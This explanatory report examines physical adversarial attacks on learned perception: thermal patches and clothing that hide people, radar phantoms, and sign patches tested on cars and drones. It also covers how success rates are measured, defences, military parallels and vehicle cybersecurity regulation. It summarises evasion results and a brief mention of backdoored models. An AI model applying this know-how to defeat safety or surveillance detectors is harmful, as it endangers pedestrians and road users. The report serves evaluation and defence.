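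An attacker may also need to know how the system combines its sensors. In the clothing study's digital tests, a pattern designed against the early-fusion detector fooled the middle-fusion detector 99% of the time but the late-fusion detector only 11.2% of the time. It fooled the separate visible and thermal detectors 1% of the time, though that test probably required both detectors to miss the person, which would make it stricter than the others. Running separate detectors alongside a fused one might therefore catch many attacks designed only for the fused detector.

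This advantage may not last once attackers expect it. The researchers designed another pattern against all four systems together, and it fooled each of them at least 96% of the time in digital tests. It also succeeded 76% to 99% of the time against four systems they had not used in the design.

Visible and thermal cameras are probably easier to fool together than a camera and a radar, because a person has much the same outline in both kinds of image. Fooling a radar as well means changing the echoes it receives. Even so, Khan and colleagues describe work in which physical objects interfered with a camera, lidar and radar at once. Only 6 of the 48 studies in their survey attacked the fusion stage, while 41 attacked the data going into a sensor. Attacks on fusion may be rare because they are difficult, or only because researchers began with easier targets.

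Most of the extra effort of fooling two bands goes into the design. Once someone has made clothing that works in both, wearing it takes no more skill than wearing clothing that works in one. A second sensor therefore hinders people who have to invent their own attack more than people who can copy or buy one.

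## What reported attack success rates measure

An attack success rate is the fraction of targets on which the perception system fails. Researchers choose which targets to count and what qualifies as a failure. In most thermal studies, a failure is a detection score below a chosen threshold in a single image. Depending on these choices, the same patch can have a success rate of 4% or 100%.

### The threshold

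*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, by Yong and colleagues, presents a patch that hides people from thermal detectors and reports its success rate across all thresholds. It also retests the infrared side of the two-band patch by Wei, Huang and colleagues, which succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but 10% at 0.6. Both figures come from the same images, so about 85% of the people scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A system with a threshold of 0.6 would have detected nine people in ten. As with other retests by rival groups, the patch may be stronger than these figures suggest.

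The threshold also matters for the new patch. A person carried the patch while walking from 45 metres to 15 metres away from a thermal camera. The table gives the share of images in which YOLOv3 missed that person.

| Distance | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 88% beyond 25 metres, measured at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.1, the rate never exceeded 11% on the same walk.

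A site could apparently defeat the patch by lowering its threshold to 0.1, but this would cause more false alarms. Suppose a fence camera analyses one image a second, or 86,400 a day. If lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the rate of false detections from one image in 50,000 to one in 500, the guard would go from fewer than two false alarms a day to about 170. Yong and colleagues don't report false alarms, so their results don't show whether a site could use such a low threshold.

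Average precision avoids the choice of threshold but can also be misleading. In digital tests, the patch lowered the scores for people by about 0.7 on average, yet YOLOv3's average precision fell only from 100% to 91%. Average precision depends on the order of the scores, so it barely changes if real people still score higher than false detections. A patch designed for Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's average precision to 21%.

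### Targets and distances

The digital tests used the roughly 120 people in the test set with the highest detector scores, a selection method also used in the original test of the two-band patch. Selecting these people probably makes the attacker's task harder, but the results don't measure how many people the detector would miss in an ordinary scene, where some are half hidden or far away and start with scores just above the threshold.

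In the walking test, the patch worked best at long range, whereas the adversarial clothing described earlier lost its effect beyond about 8 metres. Yong and colleagues suggest that the patch weakened at close range because the detector picks up more detail as the person approaches. Distant people may also get lower detection scores even without a patch, so a weaker patch is enough to hide them. In separate trials, the detector consistently recognised a companion without a patch. But Yong and colleagues do not report how often it missed an unpatched person at each distance, so it is unclear how much of the 100% success rate at 35 to 45 metres came from the patch.

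At 20 metres and a threshold of 0.5, the success rate also varied with other conditions. It was 44% when the camera was moving, 74% when the person was moving, 96% when the person stood still at night, and 100% when the patch was on the person's back. All four rates are higher than the 31% from the walk between 15 and 25 metres.

Attacks can also have a larger effect at close range. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system in actual use, by altering recorded video of the car ahead. Under the strongest attack, the model's distance estimate was wrong by an average of 34 metres when the car was within 20 metres, and by about 8 metres when it was further away. A nearby car fills more of the picture, so the attacker can change more pixels.

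A reported success rate can overstate an attack's effect if it isn't compared with how often the detector misses unaltered objects. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured a 71.2% success rate for one printed stop-sign attack on YOLOv2, averaged over nine distance ranges up to 45 metres. In the five furthest ranges, the detector missed every stop sign, altered or not. In the four nearest, it missed the altered sign 35% of the time and the ordinary one 24% of the time, so the attack added about 11 percentage points.

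### From frames to tracks

One missed frame rarely matters, because tracking software links detections over time. According to *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the software usually opens a track after detecting an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after a longer run of misses. For a camera that records 30 frames a second, the paper cites recommended settings of 6 frames to open a track and 60 to delete it.

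If every frame is independent,

chance of missing n frames in a row = (chance of missing one frame)ⁿ

Suppose a patch makes the detector miss a person in 80% of frames, and misses are independent between frames. The chance that it misses the person in ten given frames in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a tracker that deletes a track after ten consecutive misses will usually keep the track through those frames. Over 30 frames, the chance of a run of ten misses rises to about half. If the tracker deletes a track only after 60 consecutive misses, a detector with a 98% miss rate still has only about a 30% chance of missing the person in all of 60 given frames.

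The attacker does much better if the patch is in place from the start, because the system then has no track to delete. Suppose the tracker needs three detections in a row to open a track, and the detector misses the attacker in 80% of frames. The tracker then has only about a 5% chance of opening a track within ten frames. The attacker's chance of being untracked after ten frames is therefore about 95% if the system had no earlier track, compared with 11% if it did.

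Consecutive frames show nearly the same pose, distance and background, so a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next. In the extreme case, an 80% miss rate could mean that the detector misses eight people in ten in every frame and never misses the other two. It would then miss a person ten frames in a row 80% of the time, compared with 11% if frames were independent. Both cases give the same average over frames.

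Tracking can also make an attack easier. Jia and colleagues altered driving videos so that the detector lost a car's true box and reported one slightly to the side, which made the tracker infer a false direction of travel. Fooling the detector for three consecutive frames was enough nearly every time, whereas attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. These were digital tests on 20 video clips, but they show that a low per-frame success rate doesn't guarantee safety.

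### From tracks to braking and steering

Wang, Luo and colleagues fed their measured miss rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The five stop-sign attacks they tested had per-frame success rates of 5% to 71%, but none made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The detector still recognised the sign often enough while the car had room to stop. At 30 miles per hour, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and with one of the patches in place the detector recognised the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

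The simulation dropped frames at random within each distance range, as in the example above, so it may underestimate long runs of misses. Attacks that the researchers redesigned to account for the whole vehicle made the car run the sign about 70% of the time. An existing T-shirt attack, designed to hide pedestrians, led to simulated collisions 47% of the time without redesign. The collision rate rose with speed, from 0–20% at 25 miles per hour to 60–100% at 35, depending on the detector. The comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened anyway.

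*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patches in simulation on three complete driving programs from a public competition. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three, while a patch of random noise, tested on only one of them, had no effect. Patches designed to steer the car off course misled the models in two of the programs, but the car stayed in its lane. In one of these two, a rule that compared the planned direction with the GPS route overruled the model, and the attack worked once the researchers switched the rule off. In the other, the attack failed even without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands.

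Some newer planners use a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path, which leaves fewer separate steps where software could catch an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that patches raised the simulated collision rate of two such planners from 16.7% to 33.3% on one recorded drive. That could mean an increase from one collision to two in six scenes. The planners also collided in a sixth of cases without an attack, so they are poor proxies for a planner ready for road use.

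Whether an error matters can depend on details of the software. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths the paths of tracked objects and may not predict any movement for objects that are nearly still. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore work on a research model but not on Apollo. They also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that used sensor fusion.

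### Tests on commercial products

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published methods of using patches to hide traffic signs from recognition systems on four recent car models from popular brands. They designed the patches on public AI models because they had no access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of method, design model, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both affected the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

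A combination that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of around 60%. But 84 failures in 90 runs make a high overall success rate very unlikely. Results on research models also sometimes understated how well an attack would work. One of the two successful attacks used a method that had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper.

The researchers think memory is a major reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign they had detected until they drove past it, even if someone showed it for only a second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. A false sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability x at each of m independent moments,

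chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, independently, it has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign at all five and a 97% chance of making a false sign appear at least once. The results for hidden signs are therefore weak evidence of the risk from false ones, which the researchers didn't test on the cars.

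The car without memory also resisted every attack, so memory doesn't fully explain the results. The tests may also have been harder for the attacker than normal driving. The cars travelled at 5 miles per hour, which gave them about 22 seconds to detect the sign over the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

Attacks on other products have caused physical failures. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a patterned umbrella to draw three models of consumer drone towards the person they were following, and showed that this could lead to a drone's capture or a crash. Such drones typically keep their distance by holding the tracking box around the person at a constant size in the image, so they fly closer if the box shrinks. Because the box controls the drone's movement so directly, there is little to correct the error.

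*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. The paper calls for more tests on real hardware in which the vehicle responds to what its sensors record.

All of these product tests used ordinary cameras. The thermal studies and commercial radar spoofing tests described earlier did not measure how a complete system responds, and attacks on SAR recognition have not yet been tested in flight. Tracking software works on bounding boxes from any sensor, so thermal attacks may also be less effective against a complete system than against a detector alone, but the camera results don't show by how much.

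In surveillance, a guard often makes the final decision. A guard who responds only to alarms has nothing to check when the detector misses an intruder, but one who also watches the live thermal image may still easily see a person in adversarial clothing. The same attack success rate against a detector could therefore mean a serious risk at one site and a small one at another.

### What studies must state to be comparable

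To compare two success rates, a reader needs the following from both studies:

- **Targets:** how the researchers chose them, and how often the system missed them without an attack and with a plain or random patch.
- **Failure:** whether it means a low score, a wrong label, a lost track, a missed alarm or a collision.
- **Threshold:** the success rate at several thresholds, with the false-alarm rate at each.
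- **Viewing conditions:** the success rate at each distance and angle, the camera's resolution and field of view, the weather, and any movement.
- **Sample:** the number of people or vehicles, places and separate recordings, as well as the number of frames.
- **Time:** how long the runs of misses lasted, the rules for opening and deleting tracks, and whether the system had detected the target before the attack began.
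- **System:** the exact model and software version, which other sensors and later stages were running, and the vehicle's speed.
- **Attacker:** what the attacker knew about the system, and whether they designed the attack on the same model they tested.

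## Defences for learned perception, compared with military practice

Engineers can defend a trained model by cleaning up its input, training it differently or checking its answers. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) divides defences for ordinary cameras this way. With radar, engineers can also change the transmitted signal.

A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and redesigns the attack to defeat it. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke thirteen published defences for trained models, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

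A defence can also look much stronger than it is when tested against only one attack. In the hyperspectral study by Zhang and colleagues, one adversarially trained network correctly classified 92.5% of unaltered data from Houston. Its accuracy fell to 83.85% under one well-known attack, 34.20% under another and 27.52% under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

### Adversarial training with heat relations

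Adversarial training assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones used in training. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, added information about heat. The brightness of a person or a car in a thermal image changes with the weather, but which of the two is brighter changes less often. They measure how stable such a relation is across the training images:

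stability = | share of images where people are brighter − share where cars are brighter |

If people are brighter in 90% of images and cars in 10%, the stability is 0.8. If each is brighter half the time, it is zero.

During training, the method ranks the classes in each image by average brightness, first with the correct boxes and then with the boxes the detector predicts. If the rankings disagree, the image counts for more in the loss. Images with stable relations also count for more. The table gives YOLOv8's mean average precision on three public datasets, for clean images and under an attack that targets both labels and box positions.

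| Training | M³FD clean | M³FD attacked | FLIR clean | FLIR attacked | KAIST clean | KAIST attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6% | 11.8% | 68.7% | 7.9% | 74.9% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial | 71.2% | 61.3% | 59.2% | 45.2% | 62.0% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial, with heat relations | 73.9% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 52.9% | 67.2% | 56.6% |

Adding heat relations to adversarial training raised scores under attack by 6 to 9 points and made training only about 4% longer. The finished detector runs at its usual speed. However, detectors scored 5 to 8 points lower on clean images than after ordinary training, except for SSD, an older detector, which gained up to half a point in its best version. On blurred M³FD images, YOLOv8 scored 52.4%, compared with 57.3% after ordinary training.

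Zhao and colleagues published the method in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in May 2026. They tested four general detectors on all three datasets and two specialised infrared detectors on M³FD only. The average gain from heat relations on M³FD was about 3 points.

It is less clear that heat explains the improvement. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to help most when there are many classes to compare. But YOLOv8 gained an average of 7.9 points on KAIST, which contains almost only pedestrians, and 6.3 on FLIR, which has 15 classes. The method also trains the detector harder on images it handles badly, which might help regardless of why those images were chosen. Training with scrambled heat rankings would test whether heat matters, much as random placement serves as a control for adversarial clothing.

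The method changes only the training, so an attacker has no extra component to bypass. A direct attack on the finished detector is therefore an adaptive test, and the main tests appear to use such attacks. Stronger attacks could still lower the scores, as they did for the Houston network.

The defence was much less effective against patches. Zhao and colleagues simulated the infrared patches that Wei, Yu and Huang introduced in 2023, using pedestrians that the detector had recognised with high confidence. The patches succeeded 65.63% of the time, compared with about 71% without heat relations. One likely reason is that the main test attacks change every pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range, whereas a patch changes fewer pixels by much more. The result may overstate the danger from one real patch, because this attack designs a new pattern for each image.

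The method should also become less useful when the usual heat relations no longer hold, for example in extreme temperatures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the detector the air temperature as an extra input.

Adversarial training developed for one sensor can also fail on another. Zhang and colleagues tried a version developed for SAR and ordinary satellite images on hyperspectral data. Under attack, its accuracy on images of Pavia was 28.83%, compared with 75.33% for the standard method. Even with the standard method, many of the errors fell into a single class, with bare soil in particular misclassified as "meadows". A buyer who mainly needs to find bare soil would not see this in an average score.

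### Finding and repairing suspicious regions

Another approach is to look for the patch itself, and Zhao and colleagues describe two examples for thermal images. POD, by Strack and colleagues, adds random patches to the training images so that the detector learns to find people despite them. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate realistic images, to locate the altered region and fill it in.

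Both methods rely on attacks looking different from ordinary variation. This is difficult in thermal images, which contain so little texture that a cold patch may look much like a bag strap or a thick jacket. Repair carries an additional risk because the software has to estimate what was underneath. Filling a cold area on someone's chest with warm body may let the detector recover the person, but filling it with background may help to hide them.

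An adaptive attacker can design a patch that both misleads the detector and evades the software that searches for patches. The need to evade that software restricts the choice of patterns and so should weaken the attack, but only a test with such patches can show by how much. A defence's success against patches designed before it existed does not measure this.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. For patches, the usual method is to cover part of the image. Suppose a patch can be anywhere but has a known maximum size. The defender makes many copies of the image, each with a mask in a different place, so that at least one mask must cover the whole patch. That copy is the same whatever pattern the patch carries:

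masked copy with the patch = masked copy without the patch

ObjectSeeker, published by Xiang and colleagues in 2023, protects person detection in ordinary photographs by running the detector on several copies of the image, each with a different part masked, and keeping every detection from every copy. This guarantees that an adversarial pattern cannot hide a person, but only if the detector can still find that person in a copy where the mask covers the whole pattern.

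Masking defences reduce accuracy and add computing time. PatchCleanser, a related 2022 defence for models that label whole photographs, labelled 83.9% of ordinary test images correctly. It could guarantee a correct answer for 62.1% when a square patch covered up to 2% of the image. A defence that examined 36 masked copies of each frame would need more than 1,000 detector runs a second for a camera recording 30 frames a second. Keeping every detection from every copy also makes false detections more likely.

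These proofs don't depend on wavelength, so engineers could apply them to thermal images. But as of early December 2026, no published certificate appears to cover physical patches on thermal, radar or SAR detectors. Lidar has some coverage from PointGuard (2021), which gives a guarantee for models that classify point clouds, provided the attacker adds, moves or deletes no more than a certain number of points.

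Certificates would be hard to extend to the strongest thermal attacks. The clothing from Tsinghua University has patches on all sides of the body, and a mask large enough to cover every visible patch would cover most of the person. Radar is harder still, because a jammer can raise the noise across much of the radar cube. A rule that keeps every detection also cannot remove a phantom car.

A robustness certificate needs no adaptive test within its limits, because the proof covers every possible attack there. Evidence is still needed that a real attack would stay within those limits.

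### Physical checks on radar echoes

Radar defences can use known physics. For example, if the distance to a car ahead halves, its echo should become about sixteen times as strong. A phantom produced by a device at a fixed distance will not show this increase unless the attacker adjusts the power.

A radar can also vary its signal to expose false echoes. Suppose a device shifts the frequency of every chirp it returns by 20 megahertz. If the chirp's frequency rises by 100 megahertz per microsecond, the shift adds 30 metres to the apparent distance. If it rises by 50 megahertz per microsecond, the same shift adds 60 metres. A radar that alternates between the two rates would therefore register the false echo at two different distances, while a real car would stay at the same distance.

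*AttackDeceiver* uses a related idea, comparing distance and speed estimates from two interleaved signals. It is also the clearest example of a radar defence designed for adaptive attackers. If a spoofer tries to adjust to the changing signal, the phantom's speed should fluctuate in ways that are impossible for a real vehicle. A prototype built from commercial radar kits detected more than 97.9% of false targets, but that figure does not measure how often the system would reject a real car.

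Qian and Pathak (2025), in *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, arrange a radar's chirps so that natural and altered echoes leave different patterns in its output. In field tests with 77-gigahertz radars, their system reliably detected objects with false distances and speeds.

In 2020, *Who is in Control?* proposed two other checks. In one, the radar sends an unpredictable challenge and tests whether the echo matches it. In the other, it looks for small imperfections that identify the transmitter. The researchers report very high accuracy in detecting the attacks they built. A challenge should work well against equipment that has to predict the signal, but less well against a device that receives the challenge and sends it back.

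Other defences try to detect false measurements by how they differ from genuine ones. One example, according to Kortz and colleagues, is mmGuard, a 2026 defence by Geng, Zhang and colleagues against physical attacks on millimetre-wave radar. Kortz and colleagues argue that such defences make attacks harder but must fail if the false measurement is consistent with a real event. This argument is theoretical, and an attacker may be unable to produce such a measurement in practice.

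In one test, Kortz and colleagues rebuilt the target's Wi-Fi setup in another room, worked out the settings for their reflecting panel there, and moved the panel to the real site. The classifier assigned 34% of the fakes to the intended activity, when chance would give 20%. It recognised only 46.7% of even the genuine movements recorded in the replica, so an attacker who can't observe the real site is at a considerable disadvantage. They recommend keeping attackers from placing a panel near the sensors, measuring over more antennas and frequencies, and hopping to frequencies that the panel can't reflect properly.

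### Checks across time and sensors

Software can also check whether an object behaves as its label suggests. PercepGuard, presented by Man and colleagues in 2023, compares an object's path in camera footage with its predicted class. If a "person" moves like a car, the software reports a probable attack. Unlike many defences, PercepGuard was tested against attackers who knew how it worked. It detected 99% of their attacks, with false alarms on 5% of genuine objects.

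These checks assume that an attacker can't make the whole sequence consistent. Komissarov and Wool had already given reason to doubt this for radar. Their phantoms moved like real vehicles in scenarios that imitated emergency braking and sudden acceleration, so there is no obvious reason why a motion check would have rejected them in either case.

A more basic problem is that if adversarial clothing hides someone from the start, the system produces no label or path for a consistency check to examine.

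### What carries over from military practice

Civilian and military defences are most alike in their use of unpredictable signals. German radar crews shifted frequency to escape jamming, and *BlueFMCW* (2020) proposes a car radar that hops between frequencies at random. Both methods have drawbacks. If a car radar uses only a quarter of its band for each chirp, objects must be four times as far apart for it to distinguish them, unless it combines several chirps accurately. Car radars also have reason to hop because they can interfere with each other by accident.

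Some heat-seeking missiles compare two bands, and so do learned perception systems that pair visible and thermal cameras. Both defences fail when someone builds a flare or a garment that looks right in both bands.

Missiles use motion checks to reject flares, and cars can use them to reject phantom objects. In both cases, the check works until the opponent learns to imitate the expected motion.

A jammer loses its effect when the radar is close enough to its target, and engineers can calculate this distance, called the burn-through range. The parallel with adversarial attacks is weaker here. One infrared patch also became less effective as its wearer approached the camera, but adversarial clothing worked best at close range. No general law predicts whether an attack will weaken as distance falls, because the result depends on how the detector responds to detail and size.

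Outside testing has proved valuable in both fields. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke are comparable to the wartime radar fuze that its developers thought nobody could jam. Developers know which attacks they designed against and may struggle to think of others.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers can calculate how a conventional radar will behave under noise jamming from its power, its antenna and the distance to the target, but they can't work out a trained detector's weaknesses from its designers' specifications. The 2026 Tsinghua clothing, for example, fooled some detectors far more often than others, although all of them received the same kind of thermal images. Nobody could have calculated those differences from the physics of the clothing, so a manufacturer has to find such weaknesses by testing.

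Copies of a trained model also usually vary less than copies of a radar. *BlueFMCW* assumes that every car of a given model carries the same radar throughout production, much as an air force fits one radar to many aircraft, but each radar can still use its own random settings. A trained model normally has the same weights in every car, so an attack that works on one car is likely to work on the others. Anyone can buy a car and test attacks on it in private. A carmaker can't hold back part of its pedestrian detector the way an army can keep some radar settings unused until a war begins. However, a manufacturer can fix a whole fleet with one software update, whereas German technicians had to modify their radars one at a time.

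Civilian researchers also publish their methods. Zhao and colleagues released the code for their defence, and most of the thermal attacks target detectors that anyone can download. This openness helps attackers, but it also lets other researchers check and correct results, which military secrecy makes harder. Rival groups have found much lower success rates for some infrared patches than the original studies reported.

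Carmakers have no equivalent of a military threat library. A carmaker may not know who would attack its cars, or whether anyone has tried. When a detector misses a person, it raises no alarm to investigate. Carmakers could collect some evidence of attacks by having their fleets save data whenever two sensors disagree, but most of those recordings would show ordinary faults.

False alarms also limit how a car can respond. PercepGuard caught 99% of attacks but wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects. At those rates, about 83% of alarms would be correct in a battle where one object in five is a decoy. On a road where one object in a million is part of an attack, there would be about 50,000 false alarms for each correct one. A radar operator in a war can assume that strange echoes are hostile, but a car that braked for every strange echo would be dangerous even without an attacker.

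### Is machine learning rediscovering electronic warfare?

Electronic warfare is the military contest over radar, radio and other sensors that use the electromagnetic spectrum. Radar provides the best argument that machine learning is rediscovering electronic warfare. Han and colleagues describe radar spoofing as a kind of physical adversarial attack, in which the false signal has the same role as altered pixels in an image. By that definition, armed forces were making adversarial examples long before the term existed.

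The attacks have also developed in a similar way. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes how radars began to make more use of the phase of their echoes in the 1970s. Older jammers copied pulses without preserving the phase, so they could not exploit this. In the 1990s, digital memories allowed jammers to store a pulse and replay it almost perfectly, with a false distance or speed. Car radars also measure speed from phase, so Komissarov and Wool had to control the phase of their signal to make a phantom's speed convincing.

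The defences also match military practice. Calatrava and colleagues sort them into those that prevent deception, those that detect it and those that reduce its effect. Random hopping belongs in the first group and *AttackDeceiver* mostly in the other two. Calatrava and colleagues also note that the methods of deception keep changing while the principles mostly stay the same, which fits the view that research on learned perception is rediscovering military practice.

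The argument is much weaker for attacks on what a model has learned. Flares and chaff work because of the energy they emit or reflect, whereas adversarial clothing works mainly because of how its patches are arranged. Electronic warfare practice is little help in predicting which arrangements a neural network will misread. Certified defences also have no obvious counterpart in the public military record.

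Some military failures resemble those of learned models. If the veteran's account of the AIM-9P missile is right, its rules for rejecting flares were fitted too closely to American flares, much as a model can overfit its training data. But engineers wrote those rules and could inspect them, so such a fault is easier to find and correct than one spread over millions of weights.

The claim is therefore mostly right about false signals but mostly wrong about learned interpretation. "Rediscovering" is also unfair to some of the researchers. Kortz and colleagues are knowingly adapting old ideas to sensors that now appear in homes. They trace the manipulation of wireless sensing to military radar and cite a study of the radar deceptions used on D-Day.

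### A measure of how much a defence helps

Military engineers use the improvement factor to state how much more jamming power an opponent needs once a radar has a new defence. Research on learned perception has no standard equivalent. Studies usually keep the attack fixed and report how far its success rate falls. Zhao and colleagues, for example, report that using heat relations as a defence reduced the success rate of infrared patches by about 6 percentage points, but not how much larger the patches would have to be to make up that loss.

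*AttackDeceiver* comes closest, improving the strength of the wanted signal relative to interference and noise by more than 13.46 decibels, or a factor of about 22. If interference is much stronger than the noise, an attacker would need roughly 22 times the power to cancel the improvement. But power is a poor measure of the effort needed for deception because, as Calatrava and colleagues point out, a false target can be weaker than the real one, provided it exceeds the radar's detection threshold.

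For thermal detectors, researchers could compare the patch area needed to reach the same miss rate:

improvement factor = patch area needed with the defence ÷ patch area needed without it

Both tests would have to use the same distance and false-alarm rate, and the attacker would have to redesign the patch for each detector. A factor of 3 would mean that a patch covering 10% of a person's body had to cover 30%, which is harder to wear without attracting attention. The measure would leave out the time and knowledge needed to design the patch.

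## What approval of automated vehicles requires on deliberate deception

A carmaker can choose to test its detectors against deceptive objects, but whether it has to do so depends on how a country approves vehicles for sale.

Europe, Japan and many other places use type approval, in which a government authority checks a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles later and order recalls. A type-approval authority could therefore ask whether adversarial clothing can hide a pedestrian from a robotaxi before the robotaxi carries passengers, while NHTSA would usually ask after a crash.

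Either system can also require a safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer chooses most of the claims and evidence, so a safety case can discuss deception in depth or barely mention it.

### UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity

UN Regulation 155 is the main cybersecurity rule for vehicles. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne.

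UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) can be read as either excluding or covering deceptive roadside objects, such as adversarial clothing. It defines cyber security as a condition in which vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Someone in adversarial clothing touches no component and sends no signal, so a carmaker could reasonably leave the clothing out of its risk assessment. But the regulation also defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident, and it requires an exhaustive risk assessment that covers the threats listed in its Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". A strict authority could use that last phrase to ask about clothing.

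Two entries on the list come close to covering attacks on perception sensors. One is interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, which fits radar jamming and spoofing fairly well. The other is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. No entry mentions an object beside the road. The entries on spoofing concern false messages, such as those from other vehicles or positioning satellites, not false echoes.

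The listed remedies fit less well. For interference with sensors, the regulation prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, which would do nothing against a radar jammer. It suggests comparing data from different sources, but only as something that "could" help, and it lists this next to entries about falsified mileage and similar records. If a listed remedy doesn't suit a risk, the carmaker has to find another.

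What the authority tests therefore depends largely on the carmaker's own risk assessment. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures, concentrating on risks the carmaker rated high. If the carmaker rated deceptive objects as a low risk, or never considered them, the authority may not test them. It must refuse approval if the carmaker ignored a listed threat, but deceptive clothing isn't listed.

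Officials have warned against relying too much on the list in Annex 5. A 2022 workshop concluded that it should not become a checklist, according to *UN R155* (2022), a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. That favours the broader reading, but nobody seems to be rewriting the list to settle the matter. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the amendments under discussion in September 2026 concern vehicles built in several stages, the division of work between authorities, and component approvals.

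Regulation 155 covers backdoors more clearly than roadside objects. Its list of threats includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack, and carmakers have to identify and manage risks from their suppliers. A trained model is software, so a poisoned one should count. Finding a backdoor is the harder problem, and the regulation doesn't specify how to do it.

### Regulation 157 and the new rules on automated driving

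UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires that cyber-attacks not impair the system, and accepts compliance with Regulation 155 as proof. If a carmaker leaves roadside objects out of its Regulation 155 assessment, Regulation 157 has no further security requirement that covers them.

Broader rules are coming. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They consist of two texts with much the same technical content. Countries can bring Global Technical Regulation 26 into their own law whether they use type approval or self-certification, while Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals.

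Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July lists it as a draft, although some summaries describe it as adopted in June. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027, six months after the notice, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

The new rules require a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring of vehicles in use, and tests (in simulation, on a track and on public roads). Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China said its own version would add more detailed provisions.

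This approach could cover deception without naming it. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from another security company, gives the central requirement as safety at least equal to that of a competent human driver, preventing deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A driver on a well-lit street would see a pedestrian whose clothing hides them from a thermal detector, so a car that hit this pedestrian would fall short of a human driver, whatever the reason for the clothing. Researchers have published work on such clothing, so a carmaker would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

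The comparison is less helpful on an unlit road, where a human driver might hit the pedestrian too. A car with a deceived thermal camera could still be as safe there as a human driver, but much less safe than its buyers expected.

Guidance on the new rules could settle how authorities should treat deception, but the proposals so far are about computers. One, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the small computers that run a car. This would not cover a roadside reflector, which doesn't threaten a control unit. If the reflector caused a crash, the manufacturer would presumably report the crash, but possibly as an ordinary perception error.

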